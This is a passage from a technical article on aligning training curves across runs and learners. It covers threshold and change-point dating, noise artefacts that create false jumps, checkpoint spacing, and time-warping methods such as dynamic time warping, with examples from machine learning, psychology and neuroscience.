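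If Δ is 500 steps and the jump takes 100, the 400 steps before the jump all tie for the maximum, so the date depends on how the software breaks the tie. The formula also amplifies noise. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation s, the quantity being maximized has a noise standard deviation of √6 · s, or about 2.4s.

A piecewise-linear fit uses the whole curve and so depends less on single values. Aoyama and colleagues fit three joined straight segments to the attention score of induction heads, one each for the initial stagnation, the abrupt improvement and the final plateau. Such a curve has the formula

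x̂(t) = a + b₁t + b₂ · max(0, t − k₁) + b₃ · max(0, t − k₂),

where the knots k₁ and k₂ are the steps at which the slope changes. A computer searches for the values that minimize the squared distance to the measured curve, and k₁ is the transition time. The distance from k₁ to k₂ gives an estimate of the transition width as well.

A fit of this kind returns a knot even for a curve without a transition, so the researcher needs a separate test for a transition. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models that could see only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at a time, and these models' attention scores stayed roughly flat. The scores were high only because attention spread at random over so few tokens often lands on the right one. The researchers simulated how high a score random attention could reach, then excluded these models when dating the transition.

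When each measurement is a single noisy response, as in animal experiments, researchers often look for a change point in the cumulative record. If yⱼ is the result of trial j, the record is

C(n) = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ.

A simple way to find the bend where performance jumps is to draw a straight line from the start of the record to its end, at trial N, and take the trial where the record lies furthest from the line, which is where

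|C(n) − (n/N) · C(N)|

is largest. No averaging into blocks is necessary, but, as Harris's simulations showed, a search for the sharpest change can find one in a record that rises gradually.

The most elaborate method uses many metrics at once. Hu and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of a network's weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and rescaled each statistic within a run by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then fitted a hidden Markov model. This model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present one, and that the rescaled statistics z in state k follow a bell-shaped distribution with that state's own mean and covariance:

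z ~ N(μₖ, Σₖ).

The fit assigns every checkpoint to a state. To choose the number of states, Hu and colleagues held out 20% of the runs and used a criterion that rewards good predictions and penalizes extra parameters. They used the states to compare the routes that runs take, but the first checkpoint in a given state can also serve as a landmark for aligning runs.

Runs can be aligned on entry into a state only if every run enters that state. In modular addition, all runs began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, others passed through state 2, and others through states 5 and 2. Entry into state 3 could therefore align all the runs, but entry into state 2 would leave out the fast runs that skipped it. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and more time spent in it predicts later convergence. In image classification,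 all the runs went through the same states in the same order, so any of the state changes could be used to align them.

Changes of state and jumps in performance also don't always coincide. In modular addition, the training loss fell to nearly zero while the network was still in state 1, so a researcher who aligned runs only by changes of state would have missed the step at which the network memorized the training examples.

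The rules pick different points on the same rise. If accuracy rises in a straight line from 0 at step 3,300 to 1 at step 3,400, the slope rule (with a suitable Δ) and the first knot both give step 3,300, a 50% threshold gives 3,350 and a 95% threshold gives 3,395. If the gap between two rules' steps is the same in every run, switching rules only shifts the aligned curve sideways. If the transitions differ in width, the aligned mean is sharpest at the point the rule picks. Aligning on the start of the rise therefore blurs the end, and aligning on a late threshold blurs the start.

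The choice of metric can matter more than the alignment rule. Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures of the same ability in one model, and the share of repeated sequences that the model completed correctly rose slightly later than the others. That share counts only the model's top prediction, so the right token could climb from last place among 50,257 to second without changing it.

### How checkpoint spacing blurs the aligned mean

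Researchers usually measure a network only at saved checkpoints. If these are Δ steps apart and a run jumps somewhere between two of them, a threshold rule dates the jump to the later one. The delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ. Its average, Δ/2, only moves the zero point. Its standard deviation is

Δ / √12 ≈ 0.29Δ,

and this part differs from run to run, so it blurs the aligned mean in the same way as the timing spread σ blurs the plain mean. With independent errors, the aligned transition has a width of

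√(w² + Δ²/12).

For w = 100, it looks like this:

| Steps between checkpoints | Dating error | Width of the aligned transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 104 |
| 500 | 144 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 306 |
| 2,000 | 577 | 586 |

Even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, the aligned mean is much sharper than the plain mean, whose transition is about 2,000 steps wide. But the width of the aligned curve would then come almost entirely from the checkpoint spacing rather than from how abruptly the runs changed. The widening stays below about 12% if the checkpoint spacing Δ is no more than 1.7 times the width w of a single run's transition.

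The blur is easiest to see when the plotted metric was recorded more often than the one used to date the transition, such as a loss logged at every step and an accuracy tested every 500. If both metrics come from the same checkpoints, an aligned accuracy curve is 0 at the last checkpoint before the alignment point and 1 at the alignment point. The line plotted between them spans Δ steps, and its slope doesn't measure how fast accuracy rose.

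Many projects save checkpoints less often later in training. Aoyama and colleagues saved one every million tokens up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. The dating error for an instantaneous jump would therefore be about 0.3 million tokens early in training and 29 million late. An aligned mean of runs that change early could look a hundred times sharper than one of runs that change late, even if both groups changed equally fast. A researcher can avoid this by first training one or two runs to find roughly when the transition happens, then saving checkpoints densely throughout that period in the others.

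### Aligned curves of learners and agents

Psychologists call an aligned mean a backward learning curve because it is plotted backward from the moment a learner meets a criterion. It is most useful when it shows other measurements on the same axis. Žauhar and colleagues had students sort geometrical figures by rules of three levels of difficulty and rate their confidence after every answer. Accuracy rose steeply two blocks before the end and then levelled off. Confidence followed a similar path with the easiest rule but rose at a steady rate with the two harder ones, which suggests that people remained cautious after they had begun to answer correctly.

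The accuracy curve is less trustworthy than the confidence curve. A session ended when a student had classified 16 figures in a row correctly within two blocks, or after 20 blocks. Students who succeeded therefore had 100% accuracy in their last two blocks by definition, so the stopping rule produced the plateau. The rule did not constrain confidence. Students who never learned a task have a last block but no transition, and Žauhar and colleagues note that including them can create false trends. When they kept only the students who had learned all three tasks, 22 of 43 remained.

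Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, tested the all-or-none model of how children learn a concept by checking whether their accuracy improved before the last error, as it would if they learned gradually. The equivalent check for training runs is whether the aligned mean is flat or already climbing before the transition.

Moore and Kuchibhotla propose aligning recordings of brain activity in the same way. Neuroscientists usually align recordings to the start of training, but the experimenter chooses that moment, and it is a poor guide to each animal's progress. Aligning them to the point where each animal's behaviour meets a criterion would match recordings from comparable stages of learning.

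They add that behaviour shows only the latest time by which an animal must have learned something. In their laboratory's experiments, mice learned to lick for water after one tone and not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials without any reward than on ordinary rewarded ones. All the mice learned the task quickly and at a similar pace, but they showed that knowledge on rewarded trials later, and the timing varied more between animals. Aligning the animals by a criterion based on rewarded trials would therefore line up when they showed the knowledge and blur when they acquired it.

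Vega-Villar, Horvitz and Nicola (2019) used this kind of alignment in *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens*. They trained six rats to enter a food receptacle when a light or sound came on. Because the rats often entered unprompted, the researchers scored each trial by how much sooner a rat entered after the signal than after a comparable moment without one. They then found the change point in each rat's cumulative score and aligned the recordings of 186 neurons to these points.

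The neurons' response to the signal began to grow in the trials just before the change point and kept growing afterwards. Because Vega-Villar and colleagues located the change point from behaviour and then plotted neural activity, the alignment could not have produced a jump in the neural curve. But if the algorithm placed the change point too late in some rats, neural activity would appear to lead behaviour by more than it did. The rats' responses to the signal also continued to become faster and more frequent after the change point, so the aligned behaviour was not purely sudden. The researchers conclude that the gradual group curve is only partly an artefact of averaging.

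*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) aligned the training curves of reinforcement-learning agents that had to find an invisible target in a simulated maze. Agents earned a reward only for reaching the target, and each attempt ended after 200 time steps if they had not reached it. An untrained agent moves at random, so it learns nothing useful until it happens to reach the target. Liu and Borisyuk set time zero for each agent's training curve at the point where its mean attempt length first fell below 180 steps.

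Every agent then trained for another 6 million time steps and was tested at 36 checkpoints counted from its own zero. The mean at every offset after zero therefore included all agents, whereas an ordinary aligned mean includes fewer runs at late offsets. Each test used a frozen copy of the agent and a fixed set of starting positions, so a lucky streak that set the zero point could not carry over into the plotted results.

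The discarded waiting time, however, depended partly on how often a shortcut through the maze was open, which the experiment varied. Agents that saw the shortcut more often typically had a shorter wait, because a randomly moving agent finds the target more easily when the shortcut is open. Liu and Borisyuk state that the length of the wait did not affect learning afterwards, which justifies the alignment for studying what agents learn once they have started. Finding out which maze takes the least training in total would require adding the waiting time back.

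### How noise alone can produce a jump

A threshold rule sets step zero in each run to the first step where the value is above the threshold, so the value just before step zero is always below it. If the values are noisy, the average across runs will therefore rise at step zero even when nothing has changed in the runs themselves.

Suppose a learner's true accuracy is always 75%, and it is tested in blocks of six trials. By chance, it meets a criterion of at least five correct answers (83%) in 53% of blocks. Average accuracy is 89% in those blocks and 59% in the rest. If the learner's curve is aligned at the start of a series of blocks that meet the criterion, its accuracy appears to jump from 59% to 89%, even though it has learned nothing.

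The size of the false jump depends on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s and independent between measurements, the values on either side of the threshold differ by at least 1.6s on average. For a network with 50% accuracy on a 1,000-item test, s is 0.016, so the false jump can be as small as 0.025, which is negligible compared with a rise from 0 to 1. But accuracy also fluctuates because the network's weights keep changing. These fluctuations can be large in reinforcement learning, and a larger test does not reduce them.

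The artefact has a recognizable shape that depends on the alignment rule. With a sustained criterion, only the last block before zero has to be low, so the aligned curve dips just before it jumps. With a first crossing, every block before zero has to be below the criterion, while later blocks can vary freely. Under this second rule, the aligned curve for the learner in the example would stay at 0.59 before zero, reach 0.89 at zero and then settle at 0.75. The spike at zero reveals the artefact, but even without it the curve would suggest a lasting improvement of 16 percentage points.

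The slope rule creates a different pattern because it picks the step where the value is unusually low compared with its neighbours on both sides. On a flat, noisy curve with 100 checkpoints, the aligned mean would have a V at zero, about 2s deep, with a point raised about 1s on each side.

Hayes proposed backward learning curves in 1953 and, with Pereboom, warned about such artefacts in 1959 in *Artifacts in Criterion-Reference Learning Curves*. Smith and Ell observe that researchers seldom mention the problem. They tested whether it could explain their own result, in which people's accuracy rose from 0.55 before the criterion to 0.96 after it.

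They simulated learners with known true accuracies, using all 676 combinations of 26 levels before the change (0.50 to 0.75) and 26 after it (0.75 to 1.00). They ran each simulated learner through 100 blocks of six trials 10,000 times and kept the repetitions in which it reached 0.83 and stayed there for 20 blocks. The observed accuracies of 0.55 before the change and 0.96 after it corresponded to true accuracies of about 0.56 and 0.96, so alignment had added almost nothing to the jump.

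The artefact was small because a learner near chance seldom meets the criterion by luck. A learner with a true accuracy of 0.55 does so in about 16% of blocks, so excluding those blocks changes little. However, the check concerns averages over many blocks. In the single block before zero, the same learner would average about 0.49, so a jump measured between two neighbouring blocks can still be several points too large.

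Every simulated learner stayed at one level, changed at once and stayed at another. The simulation therefore shows that alignment recovers the size of a sudden change correctly, but not that a gradual learner would look gradual. To test the gradual case, Smith and Ell used ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories. ALCOVE adjusts its weights a little at a time by gradient descent, the same general method that trains neural networks.

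ALCOVE's aligned curve also jumped at the criterion. To test whether the jump was real, Smith and Ell saved the model's weights just before and just after the criterion, switched learning off, and tested each saved version for another 100 blocks. With the settings that best matched the human data, the version from the block before the criterion had a true accuracy above 0.90. It had scored below 0.83 in that block only by chance, and the jump was "essentially all artifact". They repeated the comparison for 8,960 combinations of settings, and the true changes were always small. An aligned mean can therefore show a sharp step at zero even when learning is gradual, if the learner is already close to the threshold and the measurements are coarse.

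### Safeguards against a false jump

Neural networks are easier to retest than people because their earlier versions can be saved. A researcher who has kept the checkpoints on either side of the landmark can test each one on many more items. Chance errors in the original test then no longer affect the comparison, and any difference that remains is a real difference between the two sets of weights.

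If retesting is impractical, the researcher can split the existing test items at random into two halves, use one half to find T, and plot accuracy on the other. For the learner with a constant accuracy of 75%, the plotted half would average 0.75 on both sides of zero, because luck on one set of items is independent of luck on the other. Each half has √2 times the sampling noise of the full test, so the estimates of T become somewhat less precise. Splitting also doesn't remove real fluctuations in the weights, which affect both halves alike. A sustained criterion helps against those if they are brief.

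Vega-Villar and colleagues dated each run's transition with one metric and plotted another. This protects against a false jump if the two metrics have separate sources of noise. Accuracy and loss calculated from the same test items share a source of noise, since an unlucky set of items makes both worse.

If a researcher aligns runs on metric A and plots the average of metric B, a gradual curve can mean that B changes gradually in each run, or that B changes suddenly but the lag between the two transitions varies between runs. The standard deviation of that lag replaces σ in the width formula.

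If A and B have the same timing spread σ and their transition times have a correlation of r, the lag has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2(1 − r)).

After aligning on A, the spread in B's transitions is smaller than σ only when r is above 0.5. Aligning on an unrelated metric, with r = 0, makes the spread 41% wider than in the plain mean. In the invented example, if B follows A by 200 steps in every run, aligning on A turns B's average into a clean jump at offset 200. If B instead jumps latest in the runs where A jumps earliest, and so on in reverse order, the spread grows from about 1,900 steps to about 3,600. Comparing B's average curve before and after alignment is therefore a quick visual test of whether the timings of A and B are strongly linked.

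The remaining safeguard is to run the whole procedure on artificial data in which every run is gradual. The plain mean is a suitable gradual curve, because the question is whether all the runs could have followed it. The researcher estimates the noise in each real run from its scatter around its own smoothed curve, away from the transition, and adds noise of the same size to copies of the mean curve. If the real noise persists over several checkpoints, the artificial noise must too. The researcher then dates and aligns the artificial runs by the same rule and measures the jump at zero. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a jump the procedure creates by itself.

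If each test has noise of 0.02, the gradual curve for the invented runs could not produce an aligned jump from 0 to 1 within 100 steps. A real aligned jump of 0.05 with the same noise would be much less convincing.

### What alignment removes from view

An aligned mean doesn't show when the transitions happened, so two settings with entirely different transition times can have identical aligned curves. It also leaves out censored runs, because they have no landmark to align on. If three of ten runs never change, the aligned mean of the other seven still rises cleanly to 1, and a reader who isn't told how many runs were excluded will think that training always succeeds.

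Aligning runs on one landmark also leaves the rest of each run unsynchronized. If some runs go through all their stages faster than others, earlier and later events will still fall at different distances from the landmark. Time warping with several landmarks is meant to correct this.

The offset axis also hides everything that depends on the training step itself, above all the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Researchers usually change it on a fixed schedule. Aoyama and colleagues raised it during the first 1% of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve. On such a schedule, leaving aside the brief warm-up, the learning rate at step t of a run of S steps is

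½ · (1 + cos(πt/S))

times its peak. In a 10,000-step version of the invented example, the run that jumps at step 2,000 does so at 90% of the peak rate, and the run that jumps at step 8,800 at 3.5%. The aligned mean puts both at zero. If the late run improved more slowly after its jump, a reader could not tell whether the seed or the low learning rate was responsible.

Learning-rate warm-up can cause the same confusion at the start of a run. Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 10,000 steps and noticed an early break in the loss at around step 6,000, well before syntactic attention appeared. A reader can see on the original axis that the break falls within warm-up, but if steps were counted from the attention transition, warm-up would end at a different point in every run.

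Alignment also blurs events that happen at the same step in every run. Suppose the learning rate dropped suddenly at step 5,000 in all ten invented runs, and the loss then fell a little further in each. On the aligned axis, those falls would range from 3,800 steps before zero to 3,000 steps after it, and the average would show a slow decline. Plotting each run's learning rate on the aligned axis, or marking the step of the drop on individual curves, makes such events visible again.

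## What can time warping add, and what does it destroy?

A single shift lines up only one transition per run. A time warp can line up several by stretching and squeezing each run's time axis while keeping events in order. But a more flexible warp leaves less information in the aligned curves about how fast each run changed.

### When one shift is not enough

Suppose each of the ten invented runs jumps again at twice the step of its first jump. The earliest run then jumps at steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the latest at steps 8,800 and 17,600. If we shift the runs so that every first jump is at zero, the second jumps still range from step 2,000 to step 8,800. Dividing each run's steps by its own T lines up both jumps, at 1 and 2.

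In general, a warp h gives the training step h(u) that a run has reached at a common time u, and the aligned curve is x(h(u)). A shift is h(u) = T + u, and a rescaling is h(u) = T · u. Since

log(T · u) = log T + log u,

rescaling a run is the same as shifting it sideways on a logarithmic step axis. A researcher who already plots steps logarithmically only has to slide the curves.

A scatter plot of the second transition time against the first shows whether to rescale or shift the runs. If the points lie on a line through the origin, rescaling aligns both jumps. If the second jump always came 1,500 steps after the first, the points would lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, and a shift would align both jumps. Rescaling those runs would spread the second jumps between 1.17 and 1.75 on the rescaled time axis.

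Rescaling also changes the width of each jump. If the ten runs are rescaled so that all first jumps fall at step 4,100, a 100-step jump becomes 205 steps wide in the run that jumps earliest and 47 in the run that jumps latest, although all ten jumps took 100 steps in training.

Researchers who study children's growth combine both operations in a model called SITAR (SuperImposition by Translation And Rotation). *Tanner's tempo of growth in adolescence* gives its formula, in which child i's height at age t is

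yᵢ(t) = αᵢ + g((t − βᵢ) · e^γᵢ) + error.

Here g is the average growth curve, α moves it up or down, β moves it earlier or later, and γ shrinks or stretches the age axis. Shrinking the axis makes the curve narrower and steeper. *Optimal design for longitudinal studies to estimate pubertal height growth in individuals* fits the model to the logarithm of age, so a difference in timing multiplies age instead of adding to it.

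*Four decades of socio-economic inequality and secular change* fitted SITAR to 157,067 observations of 40,484 Guatemalans aged 3 to 19. With only three numbers per child, the model explained between 69.0% and 98.3% of the variance, depending on the measurement, and did best for height.

### From landmarks to free warps

When neither a shift nor a rescaling aligns all the transitions, researchers can use warps with more freedom.

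| Method | Allowed warp | Effect on a 100-step jump |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Same displacement throughout | Stays 100 steps wide |
| Shift and rescale | One displacement and one stretch | Changes by the run's overall stretch |
| Piecewise-linear | A separate stretch between each pair of landmarks | Changes by the stretch of its segment |
| Smooth registration | Any smooth rising function, with a penalty for strong warping | Can change considerably |
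| Elastic registration | Any smooth rising function | Can take any width |
| Dynamic time warping | Any order-preserving match, including pauses | Can take any width |

A piecewise-linear warp pins several landmarks to common times and stretches the time between them evenly. *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* uses one to line up recordings from animals that press a lever, release it and then poke their nose into a port. If landmark k falls at tₖ in one recording and has a median time of mₖ, a moment t between landmarks k and k + 1 moves to

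mₖ + (t − tₖ) · (mₖ₊₁ − mₖ) / (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ).

For example, one training run might jump at steps 2,000 and 6,000, while the median jumps across runs are at steps 3,500 and 7,000. Warping moves that run's step 4,000, halfway between its jumps, to step 5,250, halfway between the medians.

Readers can inspect how landmarks were used to align the curves, but *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) lists several drawbacks: some curves lack a clear landmark or have two candidates close together, researchers can disagree about which landmarks to use, and the method ignores everything between them.

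Registration, the term in functional data analysis for aligning curves, can also work without landmarks. A computer searches for the warp that brings each curve closest to a template. The first template is often the pointwise mean. The computer aligns all the curves to it, averages the aligned curves to get a new template, and repeats. According to Marron and colleagues, the process usually settles after a few rounds.

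Warping curves to minimize the squared difference between them can badly distort curves that are already aligned. Marron and colleagues show this with two bell-shaped curves that peak at the same place but have different heights. A flexible warp reduced the squared difference from 0.500 to 0.024 by squeezing the taller part of one curve into a thin spike, which is called pinching. When only shifts were allowed, minimizing the squared difference correctly left the curves where they were.

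One remedy is to penalize strong warping. Xu, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths*, rescale time to run from 0 to 1 and minimize

∫ (x₁(u) − x₂(h(u)))² du + λ ∫ (h′(u) − 1)² du.

The second term is zero when the time axis is unchanged, and a larger λ keeps the warped axis closer to the original. Xu and colleagues warn that without such a penalty, warps can fit noise or become pathological.

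Elastic registration changes the measure of closeness instead. It replaces each curve by the square root of its slope, keeping the sign:

q(t) = sign(x′(t)) · √|x′(t)|.

Squeezing part of a curve makes it steeper over a shorter time. The area under q² therefore stays the same, so squeezing no longer hides a difference in height.

Another advantage of the elastic distance is that it is symmetric, meaning it doesn't depend on which run is warped onto the other. Suppose one run jumps to an accuracy of 1 at step 2,000, another jumps to 0.9 at step 8,800, and both train for 10,000 steps. Warping the later run onto the earlier one leaves them 0.1 apart for 8,000 steps, a total squared difference of 80. Warping the earlier run onto the later one leaves them 0.1 apart for only 1,200 steps, a total of 12. The elastic distance is about 0.05 in either direction.

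### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) works directly on lists of measurements. According to Marron and colleagues, Sakoe and Chiba published it in 1978 to align sequences of speech sounds. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) uses DTW to keep a robot in step with a planned movement and gives the standard definition.

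Let the two series be a₁, …, a_M and b₁, …, b_N, and let c(i, j) be the distance between aᵢ and bⱼ. The algorithm fills a grid with the lowest total cost of matching the first i values of one series to the first j values of the other:

D(i, j) = min{D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1)} + c(i, j).

It starts from D(0, 0) = 0 and sets the rest of the grid's outer edge to infinity. D(M, N) is the DTW distance, and tracing the cheapest choices back from that corner gives the matching. The path must satisfy three conditions:

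- Boundary: the first values match each other, and so do the last.
- Monotonicity: the path never goes back in either series.
- Continuity: each move advances one or both series by exactly one value, so no value is skipped.

Two runs could have accuracies of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 at five checkpoints. The pointwise mean of these series is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, but neither run ever had an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows D, with one series down the side and the other along the top.

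| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The DTW distance, in the bottom right corner, is zero. One path that gives this distance matches the second 0 of the first series to three 0s in the other, then matches all three 1s of the first series to the single 1 in the other.

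A band limits how far apart the positions i and j of matched values can be by requiring |i − j| ≤ L. In this example the distance is 2 with L = 0 (ordinary pointwise comparison), 1 with L = 1, and 0 with L = 2. With checkpoints every 100 steps, matching the earliest jump in the invented example to the latest would need a band of 68 checkpoints. Pathak and colleagues note that a band prevents extreme distortions and saves computation.

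Repeated matches create flat stretches. Along the path, both series become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. This combines the later run's four 0s with the earlier run's three 1s, so it doesn't preserve the timing of either run. On noisy curves, DTW can also match random bumps on one plateau to random bumps on another. Marron and colleagues call the algorithm greedy because it warps regions that seem to need no alignment.

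Averaging more than two series takes an extra step. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Trainable Time Warping*, define the DTW average as the series with the smallest total DTW distance to all the others. Finding it exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of series. The usual approximation, DTW barycentre averaging, starts from a provisional average and alternates between two steps:

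1. Match every series to the current average with DTW.
2. Replace each value of the average by the mean of all the values matched to it.

The result depends on the starting point, as the two short series show. The procedure stops at once whether it starts from 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 or from 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, because every value is already matched with equal values. Both results have a total distance of zero, as does 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The DTW average therefore shows that there was a jump but not when a typical run made it.

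Starting from the pointwise mean can be worse. The value 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1, so several matchings tie. If the software breaks ties by advancing both series together, it matches each 0.5 to one 0 and one 1, which average to 0.5 again, so the false intermediate level remains. Khorram and colleagues warn more generally that barycentre averaging is likely to get stuck on a poor answer if the initial average is far from the best one.

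Giving the warp more freedom does not always produce a closer average. Khorram and colleagues built each warp from a chosen number of sine waves and averaged sets of ten series from 85 public datasets. With 4, 8 or 16 sine waves, their method did better than an established one on more datasets than it did worse. With 32, their method was significantly better on 38% of the datasets, and the established method was significantly better on 55%.

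### Why a free warp cannot show sharpness

Take two continuous curves, x₁ and x₂, that rise strictly throughout training and share their first and last values. For every step u, there is exactly one step at which x₂ has the value x₁(u). Calling that step h(u) gives

h(u) = x₂⁻¹(x₁(u)), so that x₂(h(u)) = x₁(u).

Because h is continuous, always rises and leaves both endpoints in place, it is a valid warp, and it fits the curves together perfectly.

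This argument holds however abruptly either curve rises. Let x₁ be a straight line from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. Let x₂ rise slowly to 0.01 by step 3,300, jump to 0.99 by step 3,400 and rise slowly to 1 by the end. The warp makes the two curves identical by stretching those 100 steps of x₂ over 9,800 steps of the common axis. Their elastic distance is also zero, because elastic registration treats curves as equivalent if a warp can turn one into the other.

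Measured runs rarely fit this well. A run that jumps between two checkpoints has no intermediate values, so DTW cannot match it exactly to a run with a checkpoint halfway up the jump. The remaining mismatch is a sign of different shapes, but it would shrink if the researcher saved checkpoints more often.

With a free warp, the aligned curves are as sharp as the template. If the procedure starts from the pointwise mean, it can stretch every abrupt run to match that gradual curve. The aligned runs then average to the same curve, and the procedure stops with an apparently perfect fit. If it starts from the most abrupt run instead, even runs that improved slowly will appear to jump.

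The usual restrictions on time warping may not stop it from stretching an abrupt jump into a gradual one. A band wide enough to correct timing differences of thousands of steps also allows a 100-step jump to be spread over 1,000 steps around the same midpoint, because that moves no point by more than 450 steps. A penalty on strong warping has the same weakness. In a run of 10,000 steps, moving a jump from step 6,000 to step 3,500 adds a penalty of at least 0.27 (before multiplying by λ), while spreading a jump in the middle of the run over ten times as many steps can add as little as 0.09. A penalty weak enough to allow the first change will therefore often allow the second.

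Limiting the slope of the warp controls changes in sharpness more directly. If h′ must stay between ½ and 2, no jump can become more than twice as wide or less than half as wide. But with fixed endpoints, the run that jumps at step 8,800 then can't be aligned to the median of 3,500, because that would take an average slope of 2.5 before the jump. Shifting the runs first and then allowing a mild warp avoids this conflict.

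To measure how abruptly runs change, it is safest to allow only shifts. Free warps are better suited to features that changes in timing cannot create or remove, such as the heights and order of peaks and dips. If test accuracy in grokking runs rises and later falls again, a warp could align both the rise and the fall across runs so that the average shows the typical depth of the fall.

### Reporting the warps as data

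The warp retains the information it removes from the curves. If the template's jump takes W steps and h has a slope of s there, the run's own jump takes s · W steps. A researcher who reports the warps alongside the aligned curves therefore loses no information. *Functional Data Analysis* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes this approach from the more common one of aligning the curves and then analysing only their heights.

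For curves that only rise, a simple way to average the warps is the horizontal average described earlier, which takes the mean of the steps at which the runs reach each level. Its width from 0.1 to 0.9 is exactly the mean of the runs' widths. If nine runs take 100 steps to cover that range and one takes 1,000, the averaged curve takes 190. In the Psychonomic Society's example of five people's error rates, horizontal averaging reproduces the middle person's curve exactly. Noisy runs may cross a level several times, so they need smoothing or a rule for choosing a crossing.

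In *Functional Modeling of Learning and Memory Dynamics in Cognitive Disorders*, Battagliola, Benoit and colleagues (2025) analysed warps in an experiment that closely resembles repeated training. Seventeen mice had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in working memory, and 16 had undergone a sham operation. Each mouse pressed one lever and then had to press the other for a reward. The mice practised for 19 days, with 120 trials a day at first and 160 on the last four days. Later sessions added a delay of 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds between the two presses.

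An earlier analysis of the same mice had defined learning as three consecutive days above 80% correct. Battagliola and colleagues instead estimated each mouse's probability of success throughout training, directly from its right and wrong answers. They split each curve into an aligned curve, which describes performance, and a warp γ, which describes speed, then compared the two groups on both.

Warps need a transformation before ordinary statistics apply to them. Doubling a warp that ends at 1, for example, gives a function that ends at 2 and is no longer a valid warp. Battagliola and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of the warp's slope and subtracted its average over the whole period:

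η(s) = log γ′(s) − ∫ log γ′(u) du.

Functions of this kind can be added and averaged, and the result can be turned back into a valid warp.

The groups differed significantly during initial learning and at delays of 2 and 4 seconds, in agreement with the earlier analysis. Faster learning was also associated with higher performance at every stage of the experiment. That link is harder to interpret, because a mouse that is still improving at the end of training could count as a slow learner or a poor performer, depending on how much warping the model allows. Marron and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with parallel straight lines, which can be described as differing only in timing, only in height, or in any mixture of the two.

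### Vincent curves and stages of training

Psychologists used a simple kind of rescaling long before computers could search for warps. To make a Vincent curve, a researcher divides the training each learner needed to reach a criterion into equal fractions, then averages performance across learners at 10% of the way, 20% and so on, however many trials each learner took. The curve is named after the biologist S. B. Vincent, who published a method of this kind in 1912.

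A Vincent curve works well if slow learners go through every stage proportionally more slowly, but it can blur an abrupt change. Suppose the invented runs meet the criterion after holding an accuracy of 1 for 1,000 steps. The earliest run jumps at step 2,000 of 3,000, or 67% of the way, and the latest at step 8,800 of 9,800, or 90%. The Vincent curve therefore rises gradually between 67% and 90%, even though every run jumped. Counting steps back from the criterion, as Hayes proposed, would align all ten jumps.

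"Vincentizing", also named after Vincent, is a form of horizontal averaging for distributions of response times. Researchers average everyone's 10th percentile, then everyone's 30th, and so on. The result looks more like an individual's distribution than the ordinary average does. According to the Psychonomic Society's article, this advantage may be largely illusory, since vincentizing doesn't improve estimates of a cognitive model's parameters and works only in fairly simple cases.

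Some researchers divide each run into stages and summarize each stage separately, without building an aligned curve. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) do this in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* for PPO runs on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds per task. They asked whether common methods of choosing which version of a trained program to report will find the best one. Since the answer could depend on the stage of training, they split each run into initialization, learning and convergence.

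Echevarrieta and colleagues divide each run into stages by comparing each version's return with those before and after it. The learning stage begins at the last point where the return is less than one standard deviation above the lowest so far. Convergence begins at the first point where the return is less than one standard deviation below the best still to come. Each condition has to recur within a window of 10% of the run, so that a single unusual value cannot set a boundary. They then report the mean and standard deviation of their measures within each stage.

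Dividing runs in this way compares the same stage of learning across runs, even when one seed takes much longer to start. It cannot measure how abrupt the learning was, because the rule makes the learning stage at least one window long. In a run of 10,000 steps, one window is 1,000 steps, ten times the width of a jump in the invented runs. The rule also places the start of learning no later than about step 5,667 in runs of this length, so the run that jumps at step 8,800 would count as learning for some 3,000 steps in which its accuracy stayed at 0. Echevarrieta and colleagues advise adjusting the window for other kinds of run. The hidden Markov model in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* is an alternative that does not require every run to go through the same stages.

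### Evidence from recordings, and its absence for training runs

Neuroscientists have tested whether learned warps capture real differences in timing. In *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*, Williams, Poole and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a monkey that had to wait before reaching for a target. They estimated the warps from neural activity alone, but the warps explained 70% of the variability in the monkey's reaction time, which is good evidence that they captured real timing differences.

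Simple warps may be enough for this kind of data. *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* (Williams, Poole and colleagues, 2020) reports that piecewise-linear warps are often sufficient, and that without warping, researchers may underestimate how precisely neurons time their signals. This underestimate and the misleading width of an averaged training curve both come from combining events that happen at different times.

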